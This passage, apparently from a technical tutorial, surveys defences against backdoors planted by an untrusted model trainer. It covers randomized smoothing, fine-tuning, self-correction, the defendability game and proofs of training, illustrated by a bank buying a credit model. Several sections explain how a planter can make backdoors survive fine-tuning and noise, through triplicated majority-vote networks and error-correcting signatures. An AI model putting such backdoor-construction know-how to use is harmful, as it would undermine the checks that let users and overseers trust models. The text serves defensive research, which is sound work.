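An attacker who can only alter training data can also weaken the certificates for one class without a trigger. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) made barely visible changes to training images of ships in CIFAR-10 and left their labels correct. They chose the changes to make the certified radii for ships as small as possible in a network trained on the altered data. The certificates came from randomized smoothing, which certifies an averaged version of the model.

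With the simplest training method, which adds random noise to the images, poisoning reduced the average certified ℓ₂ radius for ships from 0.52 to 0.06. The share of ships with a correct label and a certificate fell from 85.8% to 26.8%. With two stronger training methods, the average radius fell less, from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27. The radii shrank because the poisoning made the model itself less robust, not because the certifier was at fault. In the network trained with noise, the average size of the change an attack needed to alter a ship's label fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

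An overall average can hide most of a loss in one class. With ten equally common classes, a loss of 59 percentage points in one class lowers the average by only about six points if the others are unaffected. The bank should therefore measure certified accuracy separately for each group of applicants that matters to it.

### Conditions for relying on a certificate

Before relying on a certificate for Snoogle's model, the bank needs a certifier that is sound for the arithmetic the bank's computers use. The certificate should state the number format, the rounding rules and the orders in which numbers may be added, and the bank must keep to them. The bank must also run exactly the weights and software that it certified, including any code that rescales inputs or converts outputs into labels. Finally, it has to trust either the certifier's program or an independent check of the program's calculations.

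Even then, a trigger can produce inputs unlike those in the bank's sample, so the bank has to certify each application as it arrives and have enough loan officers to handle a surge in applications that can't be certified. A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so the bank needs separate evidence that the label is right.

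## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Many networks have no useful certificates, and a bank that has already bought such a network from Snoogle may be unable to replace it. The bank can instead change the model, or the way it uses the model, so that any backdoor stops working, without knowing whether Snoogle cheated. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues studied two such approaches, further training and random noise, and later work has added others.

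### Fine-tuning and the persistence theorem

In fine-tuning, the bank briefly continues training the delivered model on its own data. Gradient descent moves all the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The bank hopes these steps will disturb the backdoor with far less training than a new model would need.

The signature backdoor usually survives this. The bank's data contain no valid signatures, so the verification circuit rejects every training example. If the circuit ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, that unit returns zero on all of them. Small changes to the weights before it then don't affect the loss, so their gradients are zero and gradient descent doesn't change them.

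Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general persistence theorem. For any network N, a planter can quickly build a network N′ that gives the same output as N on every input, is about three times as large and has one extra layer. Every loss has a zero gradient on N′, so gradient descent never changes N′.

The proof assumes units that output exactly 0 or 1. The planter places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote by checking whether their outputs sum to at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's output, which leaves the majority unchanged. The final unit also tolerates small changes to its own weights and threshold. Unmodified copies always agree, so their sum is 0 or 3, and a threshold of 1 or 2 would also work. The weight on one copy could fall from 1 to −½ without changing the result, because the other two would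 still contribute 2. No small change to a single weight therefore affects the network's output on any input, so every derivative is zero.

The theorem gives the planter weaker protection than it seems to. A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a zero derivative everywhere except exactly at its threshold, so plain gradient descent cannot train an ordinary network of such units either. The proof also covers only losses that depend only on the network's outputs, but many developers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights whose gradient is not zero. Adding random noise to all the weights at once could also change all three copies.

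The vanishing gradients are also easy to notice. A bank that tried to fine-tune N′ would see no change in the loss, and anyone who read the weights would find three identical copies whose outputs are combined by a vote. They could keep one copy, replace its step units with smoother ones and train that. The signature circuit might still survive, for the reason given above, but the planter could no longer pass as an honest trainer.

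Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive gradient descent. A rough calculation suggests that the Fourier key is fragile. With 10,000 inputs and a key of length 20, each list of weights g has a length of about 100. If fine-tuning moved each list by 1.25 (a little over 1% of its length) in a random direction, the product ⟨g, s⟩ would typically shift by about 0.25, and adding the key would no longer reverse the feature. However, gradient steps don't go in random directions, and the original construction never trains these weights.

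### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing leaves the model's weights unchanged. The bank makes many copies of an input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to turn this procedure into a certificate.

Let p be the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy of x to the most common label, and suppose p is above one half. The smoothed label then stays the same for every change of ℓ₂ length below

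σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, and moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r. Because the model may be hostile, we consider the arrangement of labels that would take the most votes from the winning label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with the winning label on the side the cloud is leaving. If that side initially holds a share p of the cloud, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. The winning label therefore keeps its majority for any move shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), even if a planter designed the arrangement of labels.

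With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21, more than twice the largest change in the image version of the signature backdoor, 0.089. At this noise level, the winning label needs 64% of the votes to cover 0.089 and 97.7% to cover the common benchmark radius of 0.5.

The bank doesn't know p and has to estimate it by counting votes. Suppose 860 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. By Hoeffding's inequality, p is then at least 0.80 with 99.9% confidence, which gives the radius of 0.21. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1, so the number of copies limits the radius. The table shows this limit for σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

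| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified ℓ₂ radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

Smoothing takes far more computation than interval bounds because each decision requires hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. That is easy for a small loan classifier but might be impractical for a network with billions of weights. But smoothing works for any architecture and doesn't require access to the weights.

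The model must also classify noisy inputs well, so developers usually add noise during training. If Snoogle delivers a model that classifies noisy inputs poorly, p will be low and the bank will get few certificates. The bank can measure this before paying. The bank must also generate the noise itself, because a planter who could predict the noise could look for inputs that win the vote on those particular copies.

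### Why queries are enough

The bank can smooth the model using only queries. This doesn't contradict black-box undetectability, because the certificate covers the smoothed model that the bank builds, not the one Snoogle delivered. Every input to the delivered model still has a planted example within a distance of 0.089, but the smoothed model has none within the certified radius of a certified input.

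Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically moves a brightness value by about 64 steps. This destroys any signature in the lowest bits, so smoothing the backdoored model gives the same answers as smoothing the honest one. The certificates are also the same, so the bank can't use them to tell whether Snoogle planted a backdoor. If the bank skips the noise and uses g directly, it has no protection.

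Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors. In their example, a company called Eve supplies the US tax authority with a model that flags fraudulent tax returns. Eve might sell small changes that get a fraudulent return past the model, much like Snoogle's cleaning service, or keep a secret whitelist of people whose returns always pass. To implement the whitelist, Eve can corrupt the model's answers in a neighbourhood around each favoured return, so that most of the noisy copies used in smoothing also get the wrong label. These neighbourhoods may contain so little ordinary data that the model's accuracy doesn't suffer.

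This objection is correct for the whitelist. The smoothed model would give a wrong label with a valid certificate, because the certificate guarantees only that the label is stable. But the objection is too broad when applied to the cleaning service. If an applicant's original profile receives a certified refusal, no change within the radius can turn it into an approval, whatever Snoogle did to the model.

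### The 2022 immunisation theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to regression, where the model h returns a number between −1 and 1, such as a credit score. They replace h(x) by its average over noisy copies,

h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)]

where t is normal noise with standard deviation σ. Their theorem has two parts:

- For any h and any two permitted inputs x and y, |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖.
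- The average error of h̃ is at most 2Lσ√d higher than that of h, if the true score changes by at most L per unit of ℓ₂ distance and the inputs are spread uniformly over a region of finite volume.

The robustness part requires no assumption about the model or the data, which is essential when the model comes from Snoogle. The published proof mistakenly omits the cross term when expanding a squared distance, but the claim is still true, with a smaller constant. Since h lies between −1 and 1, the two averages differ by at most twice the total variation distance between the two noise distributions. This gives a constant of 0.80/σ instead of e√2/σ ≈ 3.84/σ. At σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.089 can therefore move the score by at most 0.28. The published constant would give a bound of 1.37, more than half the full range.

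The accuracy part is much weaker. Suppose an input has d entries between 0 and 1, σ is 0.25, and the bank will accept an increase of 0.1 in the average error. Then L can be at most 0.2/√d. Opposite corners of the input space are √d apart, so the true score could vary by no more than 0.2 over all possible inputs, and a model of it would be of little use to most banks.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with binary inputs in which the true score gets smoother as d grows, with L = d^(−3/4). For a model with average error ε, they set σ = εd^(1/4) and conclude that it takes on the order of √d flipped bits to change the smoothed score drastically. This works only for very large inputs. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, σ is 1, and even the better constant allows a single flipped bit to move the score by 0.80. The bound guarantees their target, a movement of at most 0.25, for one flipped bit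 only when d reaches about a million.

The bank doesn't need the accuracy part because, as the paper points out, it can smooth the model, measure the new error on held-out data and decide whether that error is acceptable. The robustness part holds in any case.

The bank has to estimate the average h̃(x) by sampling. The paper describes the number of queries as constant, meaning that it doesn't grow with the model or the input, but the constant can be large. By the paper's bound, estimating h̃(x) to within 0.01, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, takes about 152,000 queries. Estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 1,500.

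### A planter who knows the noise level

A planter who knows σ can design a backdoor that survives the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that error-correcting codes make the signature construction less brittle. The planter stores each bit of the signature redundantly, so the verifier can still recover the signature after noise corrupts part of the input. The planted changes must then be much larger than σ, outside the range that smoothing covers.

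To estimate the size of the change, suppose the planter assigns an equal share of an image's brightness values to each of 512 signature bits, and stores each bit by raising or lowering all the values in its share. The verifier averages over the share, which cancels most of the noise. If each bit must stand out from the remaining noise by three standard deviations, the total ℓ₂ change is about 3σ√512, ignoring what the original image contributes. At σ = 0.25 this is about 17, far larger than any radius in the table above.

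Larger images favour the planter because each value needs a smaller change, which is harder to notice. An image with 3,072 values has six per bit, and each must change by about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is plainly visible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, or 294 per bit, and each must change by only 0.044, about 11 brightness steps.

The bank can add more noise, but the model's accuracy falls as σ grows. In the extreme case that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, enough noise to stop the backdoor makes the model useless on ordinary inputs. They recommend smoothing only with caution and suggest that the bank look for large changes by other means.

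### Correcting a model with its own answers

For some tasks, the bank can remove a backdoor however large the planter's changes are. It runs the model on random inputs and works out the answer it wants from the outputs.

Suppose the correct label of a number x from 0 to 100 is the remainder of 7x after division by 101. Snoogle's model is right on at least 90% of inputs, but Snoogle has corrupted its answer for x = 20. The bank picks a random number u, say 55, and asks for the labels of 55 and of 20 − 55, which is 66 modulo 101. The model returns 82 and 58. Their sum is 140, which is also 7 × 20, so its remainder, 39, is the correct label for 20.

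Each of the two queries is a uniformly random number on its own. Snoogle has corrupted at most a tenth of all inputs, so both answers are correct at least 80% of the time. If the bank repeats this with 15 different values of u and takes the most common result, it will be wrong less than 0.5% of the time. Computer scientists have used this technique, random self-reducibility, since the 1980s to correct programs that fail on some inputs.

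Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define secure mitigation in terms of a mitigator, an efficient algorithm that can query the delivered model and draw labelled examples from the true data. A global mitigator returns a complete clean model, while a local one returns only the label for a given input. For either kind to be secure for a family of data distributions, each distribution in the family must have a "canonical" distribution of clean models that does not depend on the delivered model. For any delivered model with error at most ε₀, the mitigator's output must have error at most ε₁ and be practically the same as a draw from the canonical distribution.

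The planter chooses the model after the canonical distribution is fixed and so has almost no influence on what the bank uses. In the strictest version, "practically the same" means a negligible total variation distance. A looser version for numerical labels requires every prediction to be within a tolerance δ of the canonical model's, except with negligible probability. The bank can test the condition on the model's error using on the order of 1/ε₀² examples. It must either trust that the condition on the data holds or check it separately.

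The table lists the cases they cover, where n is the number of input entries.

| True labels are close to | Inputs | What the mitigator returns | Growth of errors, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | Uniform strings of n bits | A complete clean model | Constant factor |
| A linear function | Uniform on a bounded convex region | One label at a time | n |
| A linear function plus harmless random noise | The same | One label at a time, correct on average | n^0.9 |
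| A polynomial of degree d | The same | One label at a time | (nd²)^d |

For linear functions of real numbers, the bank can't subtract a random input from its own, because the result may fall outside the permitted region. The mitigator instead draws two random points on a straight line with the input x\*, so that each point alone is uniformly distributed over the region. It fits a line through the labels at these two points and extends it to x\*. It repeats this along other lines through x\* and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't spoil the result.

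This becomes inaccurate in high dimensions. Let x\* be the centre of a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions. A random point in the ball is typically about 0.99 from the centre, so both points lie near the surface and close to each other. Suppose they are at distances 0.99 and 0.98 and have labels 4.98 and 4.96. The line through them gives the correct label, 3, at the centre. If the first label is too high by 0.001, the line gives 2.90 instead, an error about a hundred times larger. The theorem therefore guarantees a corrected label within δ only if the delivered model is within δ/(20n) of the true labels on nearly all inputs. For δ = 0.1 in 100 dimensions, those errors can be at most 0.00005.

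The mitigator needs no labelled examples, and its number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. The version for labels with harmless noise does use some examples, which it compares with the model's answers to estimate and subtract any bias that the planter introduced.

The result for Fourier-heavy functions is stronger because it yields a whole model. Any function of n bits, each written as +1 or −1, is a weighted sum of products of some of those bits. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least τ. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. If the delivered model is accurate enough, it must give noticeable weight to every product that appears in the true function. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds those products by querying the model.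 The mitigator then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from fresh labelled examples.

For functions whose products involve at most log₂ n bits, mitigation can take far fewer steps than learning. The standard learning algorithm takes on the order of n^(log n) steps, about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000, while mitigation takes a polynomial number. But mitigation requires that the delivered model be wrong on at most about 1/n² of inputs, or one in a million in this example.

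Practical networks are far from meeting these conditions. Photographs and loan profiles are not uniformly distributed, and nobody knows a simple formula for their labels. If the true rule is linear, a bank with 20 numbers per profile could learn it from a modest number of past loans and would not need Snoogle. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables, errors could grow by a factor of about 700 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work for real models.

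### Which models a defender can protect

The bank could also keep the model as it is and try to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible by means of a game:

1. The attacker chooses a data distribution and an original function f from a given class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
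3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of the data.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f\* with x\*, and has to tell which. Each case has probability one half.

The defender sees a full description of the function they receive and random inputs labelled by that function. A class is ε-defendable with a given confidence if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

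The trigger x\* has to be drawn at random, and the attacker has to commit to f before the draw. Otherwise the defender could lose even on a trivial class, such as functions that return 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x\* in advance could choose an f that returns 1 there and an f\* that returns 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 at one random input, along with an input where it returns 0.

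If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of points to which functions in the class can assign labels in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides constant factors. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. When ε is around 1/VC or larger, an attacker may be able to win a substantial share of the games.

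The defender predicts the label of the input from other examples and compares the prediction with the function's answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a classical algorithm can use 100,000 examples labelled by f to predict the label of a random input with an error rate of at most 1%. If the defender has f\* instead and ε is one in a million, there is at most a 10% chance that f\* and f differ on any of those examples. The defender makes these unlucky samples harmless by repeating the prediction with new examples and taking a majority vote.

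The limit in the other direction comes from an attacker who spreads the data evenly over a set of VC points and flips only the trigger's label. Every combination of labels on these points is possible, so the flipped label doesn't stand out.

Efficient defenders can do less. Christiano and colleagues show that such defenders can defend every class that an efficient algorithm can learn, and some others. When inputs are uniformly distributed, for example, they can defend polynomial-size decision trees in the time it takes to evaluate one tree. But they cannot defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits if indistinguishability obfuscation and certain pseudorandom functions exist, because the attacker can then deliver obfuscated code that hides the altered point.

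Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defence works for all networks. The theorem doesn't rule out a defence for the networks that ordinary training produces, since nobody has shown that these networks can hide a trigger as well as obfuscated code does. But the positive result is of little use for them, because a network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights and nobody knows an efficient algorithm that provably learns large networks in general.

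The game also differs from the bank's situation because its trigger is an ordinary input drawn from the data, whereas a planted example with a signature almost never occurs in the data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that their own model is the opposite, with nature supplying the data and the attacker choosing the input. That is closer to what happens when Snoogle's customers apply for loans.

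### When detecting an attack is harder than answering it

The 2022 theorems show that it is hard to detect a backdoored model, but the bank may still be able to detect a suspicious input. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences against such inputs. In both, an honest trainer publishes a model f, and an attacker who has seen f returns a batch of inputs. Defence by detection must flag the batch if f makes too many mistakes on it. Defence by mitigation must either flag the batch or answer it correctly by some other method. Both defences may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

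For classification, they prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f's answers along with its own warnings. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with f's and flags the batch if they differ too often. This works because each input has only one correct label, so the two must disagree whenever the mitigator is right and f is wrong. The conversion raises the permitted error rates by constant factors.

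Gluch and Goldwasser leave open whether the equivalence holds when the trainer is hostile, but the bank can still try the comparison. The delivered model gives a planted example with a signature Snoogle's label, while the smoothed model usually gives it the original label. The disagreement would give the bank an input that sets off the backdoor, which no auditor could find unaided. The comparison would also raise false alarms. If the delivered model labels 92% of ordinary inputs correctly and the smoothed one 80%, they disagree on at least 12% of them.

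The equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at least ⌊√k⌋ levels higher. A model trained on K examples can answer inputs up to about level K. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back to the model as a harder input until the model fails. With K = 10,000, this takes about 200 rounds.

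Half of all ordinary inputs in this task are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts the hard input too, and no efficient detector can tell it from the others. The defender can still answer it by drawing about √K fresh examples that the attacker hasn't seen, 100 in this case, and using them to build a slightly stronger model. That model can handle any input that an attacker with far fewer than K examples can produce.

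The proof assumes strongly unforgeable signatures, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. Under those assumptions, detection is impossible even for a defender who uses polynomially many examples against an attacker who uses a constant number. The task is artificial, and the defender's advantage comes from holding back a stronger model than the one they published. A bank whose only model came from Snoogle would have to collect data and train that stronger model itself.

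## Proving how the model was trained

Instead of examining or altering the finished model, the bank can ask Snoogle to prove that it trained the model honestly. A training procedure is a program that takes data D and random numbers r and returns a model. Snoogle would have to convince the bank that the delivered model h is what the agreed program returns on the agreed data:

h = Train(D; r), for some r

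The Fourier backdoor meets this condition because it changes only r, and it stays hidden even from a bank that sees r. A useful proof must therefore also show where r came from.

### Who chooses the random numbers

In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three fixes. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it sampled them properly, or several parties can generate them together. In each case, the parties only need to agree on a short seed, such as 256 bits, because a public pseudorandom generator can expand it into as many numbers as the training uses.

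The simplest option is for the bank to choose the seed and send it only after Snoogle has committed to the data and the program, so that Snoogle can't adapt them to the seed. But as Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, this is too expensive with many buyers, because Snoogle would have to train a new model for each. A second bank also can't be sure that the first one chose its seed at random.

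To prove that it sampled the seed properly, Snoogle could compute the seed with a hash function, whose output looks random and can be steered only by trial and error. If Snoogle hashes a commitment to the training data, it can vary the random padding inside the commitment until it gets a seed it likes. If it hashes the data directly, it must do a lot of extra work to prove that it hashed the right data, and it could still get a new seed by changing one harmless example. A public beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times, avoids this problem if Snoogle commits to everything else first, but then everyone has to trust the beacon.

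Snoogle would not get the Fourier backdoor by trying many seeds. With an honest draw, the product of a feature's weights with the key lands within 0.01 of a half-integer about one time in 50. The chance that this happens for all 10,000 features is about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹⁰. There are about 10⁷⁷ seeds of 256 bits, and fewer than 10⁹⁰⁰ keys that change 100 of 10,000 entries, if we round each entry to four decimals. So almost certainly no pair of seed and key works, provided that the generator behaves like a truly random source and Snoogle did not design it.

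However, a dishonest trainer can still benefit from choosing among seeds. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models that differed only in their seeds and compared them with a reference model. They report that choosing the seed lets a trainer bias up to 13.4% of confident predictions (those with a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55) towards the opposite class. Snoogle could use this to get a particular applicant approved, but not to clean any profile on demand.

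### Tossing coins jointly

The third repair uses a protocol for tossing coins between people who distrust each other, which Blum published in 1981. Snoogle and the bank could agree on a seed this way:

1. Snoogle picks a random string a of 256 bits, adds random padding, and sends the bank a hash of both.
2. The bank picks its own random string b of 256 bits and sends it openly.
3. Snoogle reveals a and the padding, and the bank checks that they produce the hash from step 1.
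4. Both compute the seed by comparing a and b bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

For example, the four-bit strings a = 1011 and b = 0110 give the seed 1101. The seed is random as long as at least one party chose its string at random. The bank can't adapt b to a because the hash hides a, and Snoogle can't change a after seeing b because it would have to find another string with the same hash.

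Snoogle learns the seed at step 2, so it can still refuse to reveal a if it dislikes the result. If the bank then agrees to start again, the probability that a single bit takes Snoogle's preferred value rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The bank should therefore treat a refusal as a breach of contract.

More parties can join the coin toss if everyone commits before anyone reveals. As long as no one refuses to reveal, one honest participant is enough to make the seed random. A regulator and several banks could take part in one toss and all rely on the same training run, so there is no need to retrain for each buyer.

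### Proving every step without revealing it

Snoogle still has to show that it used the seed. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, it first publishes commitments to the data and the model, which fix both without revealing them. It then writes every calculation in the training run as equations between hidden numbers and proves that all the equations hold. The bank learns nothing else, and an efficient cheater has only a negligible chance of passing.

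Proving how a model was trained is difficult because of the amount of computation it takes. The system that Garg, Goel and colleagues published in 2023 handles logistic regression, a simple linear model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that this system takes 72 seconds, excluding a preparatory phase, for one pass over 262,144 examples with 1,024 entries each, and produces a 350-megabyte proof.

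*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that can prove the training of an image classifier with ten million parameters. Kaizen merges the proofs for all the updates into one proof of 1.63 megabytes, which the buyer can check in 130 milliseconds however long the training was. But each update on 16 images takes 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving one pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 33 days, and proving a hundred passes would take nearly nine years.

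*zkDL* (2023) reports taking less than a second to prove each update on 64 examples for an eight-layer network that also has ten million parameters. At that speed, proving a hundred passes over 50,000 examples would take less than a day. The two networks differ, so the figures don't show how much faster one method would be on the other's task.

Newer systems can prove how a language model was fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the forward pass, the gradients and the weight updates for models with billions of parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step, so a thousand steps would take roughly five to nine hours. The final proof is about 4 to 6 megabytes and takes under 200 milliseconds to check. Neither system proves how the original model was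 trained, which would take far more computation.

### Repeating the training

An auditor with enough computing power can run the training again and compare the results, but rounding differs between graphics processors, so the runs diverge even when the trainer is honest. Older schemes tolerated small differences between saved checkpoints, but later work showed that a dishonest trainer could forge the checkpoints.

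Srivastava and colleagues make the auditor's training run match the trainer's exactly. Both calculate in double precision and round to single precision after each layer, which usually removes the differences between their machines. Occasionally the two machines get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded values near a boundary and the auditor copies those choices. Both also keep hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first interval where the runs diverged, and a judge needs to repeat only that interval.

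They tested this by training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for ResNet-50 takes up 96 megabytes per update, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 passes over CIFAR-10.

The log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom, because the trainer could record either rounding choice for each value near a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, but leave a full analysis to future work. In their ResNet-50 run, the auditor corrected about 25 values per update, or some two million in total. When they rounded to fewer bits, the corrections fell to zero in both tasks, so coarser rounding may be safer.

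In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the client hires at least two providers to run the same program. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step, then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and repeats only that operation. The client gets the correct model if at least one provider is honest, but may accept an incorrect one if they all collude. Because the client specifies the initial weights, *Verde* includes the 2022 paper's first repair for randomness in those weights.

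Verde needs no rounding logs because it makes all hardware perform additions in the same order. This slowed training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%. Hiring two providers at least doubles the cost. Arun and colleagues expect the total to stay below ten times the cost of ordinary training, compared with 10,000 times or more for cryptographic proofs.

The same company, Gensyn, later applied this approach to a whole pretraining run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 processors for 29.5 days. They published the data, the code, a hash for every update and a full checkpoint every 100 updates. Anyone can replay part of the run on a single machine, and the numbers must match exactly. The run cost about five times as much as it would have with standard software.

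Whether this exposes a backdoor depends on how much of the run people replay. At the main batch size, the run has about 85,000 updates, or 848 stretches between checkpoints. At the published speeds, replaying one stretch would take about a day on a single H100. If Gensyn had tampered with one update, an auditor replaying one random stretch would have a 1 in 848 chance of covering it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to cover the whole run together. The auditors must also trust the shared library of operations, which the paper describes as proprietary.

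The table compares the systems for which the published figures allow it.

| System | Model | Cost | Proof or record | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg, Goel and colleagues | Logistic regression with 1,024 inputs | 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 examples | 350 MB | Secure cryptography |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per update on 16 images | 1.63 MB | Secure cryptography |
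| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA additions to a language model | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step | About 4 to 6 MB | Secure cryptography and a trustworthy starting model |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Up to 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times ordinary training, plus the audit | Rounding log of 20 MB (GPT-2) or 96 MB (ResNet-50) per update | One honest auditor with access to the data and the training details |
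| Verde (Arun and colleagues) | Language model, 1 billion parameters | 2 to 10 times ordinary training in total | Hashes and stored checkpoints | One honest provider |
| Open-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | Language model, 1.61 billion parameters | About 5 times ordinary training, plus the audits | One hash per update and a checkpoint every 100 updates | Honest auditors who together replay every update |

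Trainers can also use secure hardware that attests which program it ran. This requires much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the attestation key from even one processor can defeat this method.

### Proofs about the result instead of the run

Some methods prove a property of the finished model instead of following the whole training run. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) study when checking that a model is approximately correct takes fewer resources than learning one. For functions that are sums of a few simple terms, a buyer with only random examples can check the work of a seller who can query the true function. For another class, checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*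 (2024) adds protocols for further classes of Boolean functions. These are theoretical results about simple functions, not systems for neural networks.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical today to prove every gradient calculation for a large language model, so in *zkLLMPoT* the trainer proves the model's loss instead. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what loss the model achieves on them. For the operations the researchers measured, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The buyer can check it in under half a second.

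Neither approach rules out a backdoor. Both establish only how well the model performs on ordinary or chosen inputs, and the signature backdoor practically never changes the model's output on those inputs.

Tan and colleagues prove a stronger statement for training problems that are convex, which means roughly that the loss has the shape of a bowl. With a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights, there is exactly one best list of weights w\*, and any other list w satisfies

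‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss. The gradient is zero at w\* and must grow by at least λ for each unit of distance from it. If λ is 0.25 and the gradient has length 0.001, the delivered weights are within 0.004 of the best ones. The seed no longer matters, and the statement to prove doesn't get larger with the number of updates. In tests on logistic regression and a related linear method, the calculation to prove was up to 246 times smaller than for a proof of the full run.

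This could help a bank that uses logistic regression, but it would not stop the Fourier backdoor by itself. Training that network's output weights can be a convex problem, but the best weights depend on the random features. Snoogle could plant the features and still find the best weights for them.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of how the model was trained does not show that the data are good. If Snoogle adds poisoned examples before committing to the data, it can still truthfully prove that it trained on the committed data. Donaghy and colleagues publish their data, so anyone can look for such examples. A zero-knowledge proof hides the data, so the bank should supply the examples or require proof that every example came from an approved set. The joint seed should also determine which examples the program uses and in what order.

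The training program itself may contain the backdoor. Snoogle could propose a program whose last step attaches a signature check to the trained network, and its proof that it ran that program would be valid. A subtler program might include a fixed table of numbers that Snoogle describes as features tuned for credit data. If the table contains the planted Fourier weights, the coin toss doesn't affect them, and the bank can't recognise them.

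A pre-trained component raises the same problem. A proof of LoRA fine-tuning shows how someone changed a public starting model, but that model may already contain a backdoor. LoRA freezes the original weights, so a backdoor in them may well still work after fine-tuning. The bank would also need either a proof of the original training or a starting model, such as Open-1B, whose training others have replayed.

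Finally, the bank has to check that the model it runs is the one the proof covers, which it can do by comparing hashes.

### Buying computation and buying expertise

If the bank needs only computing power from Snoogle, it can write the whole program, supply the data and help choose the seed. A valid proof then covers everything Snoogle could have influenced. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the trainer's extra work the less serious drawback, since better technology may reduce it.

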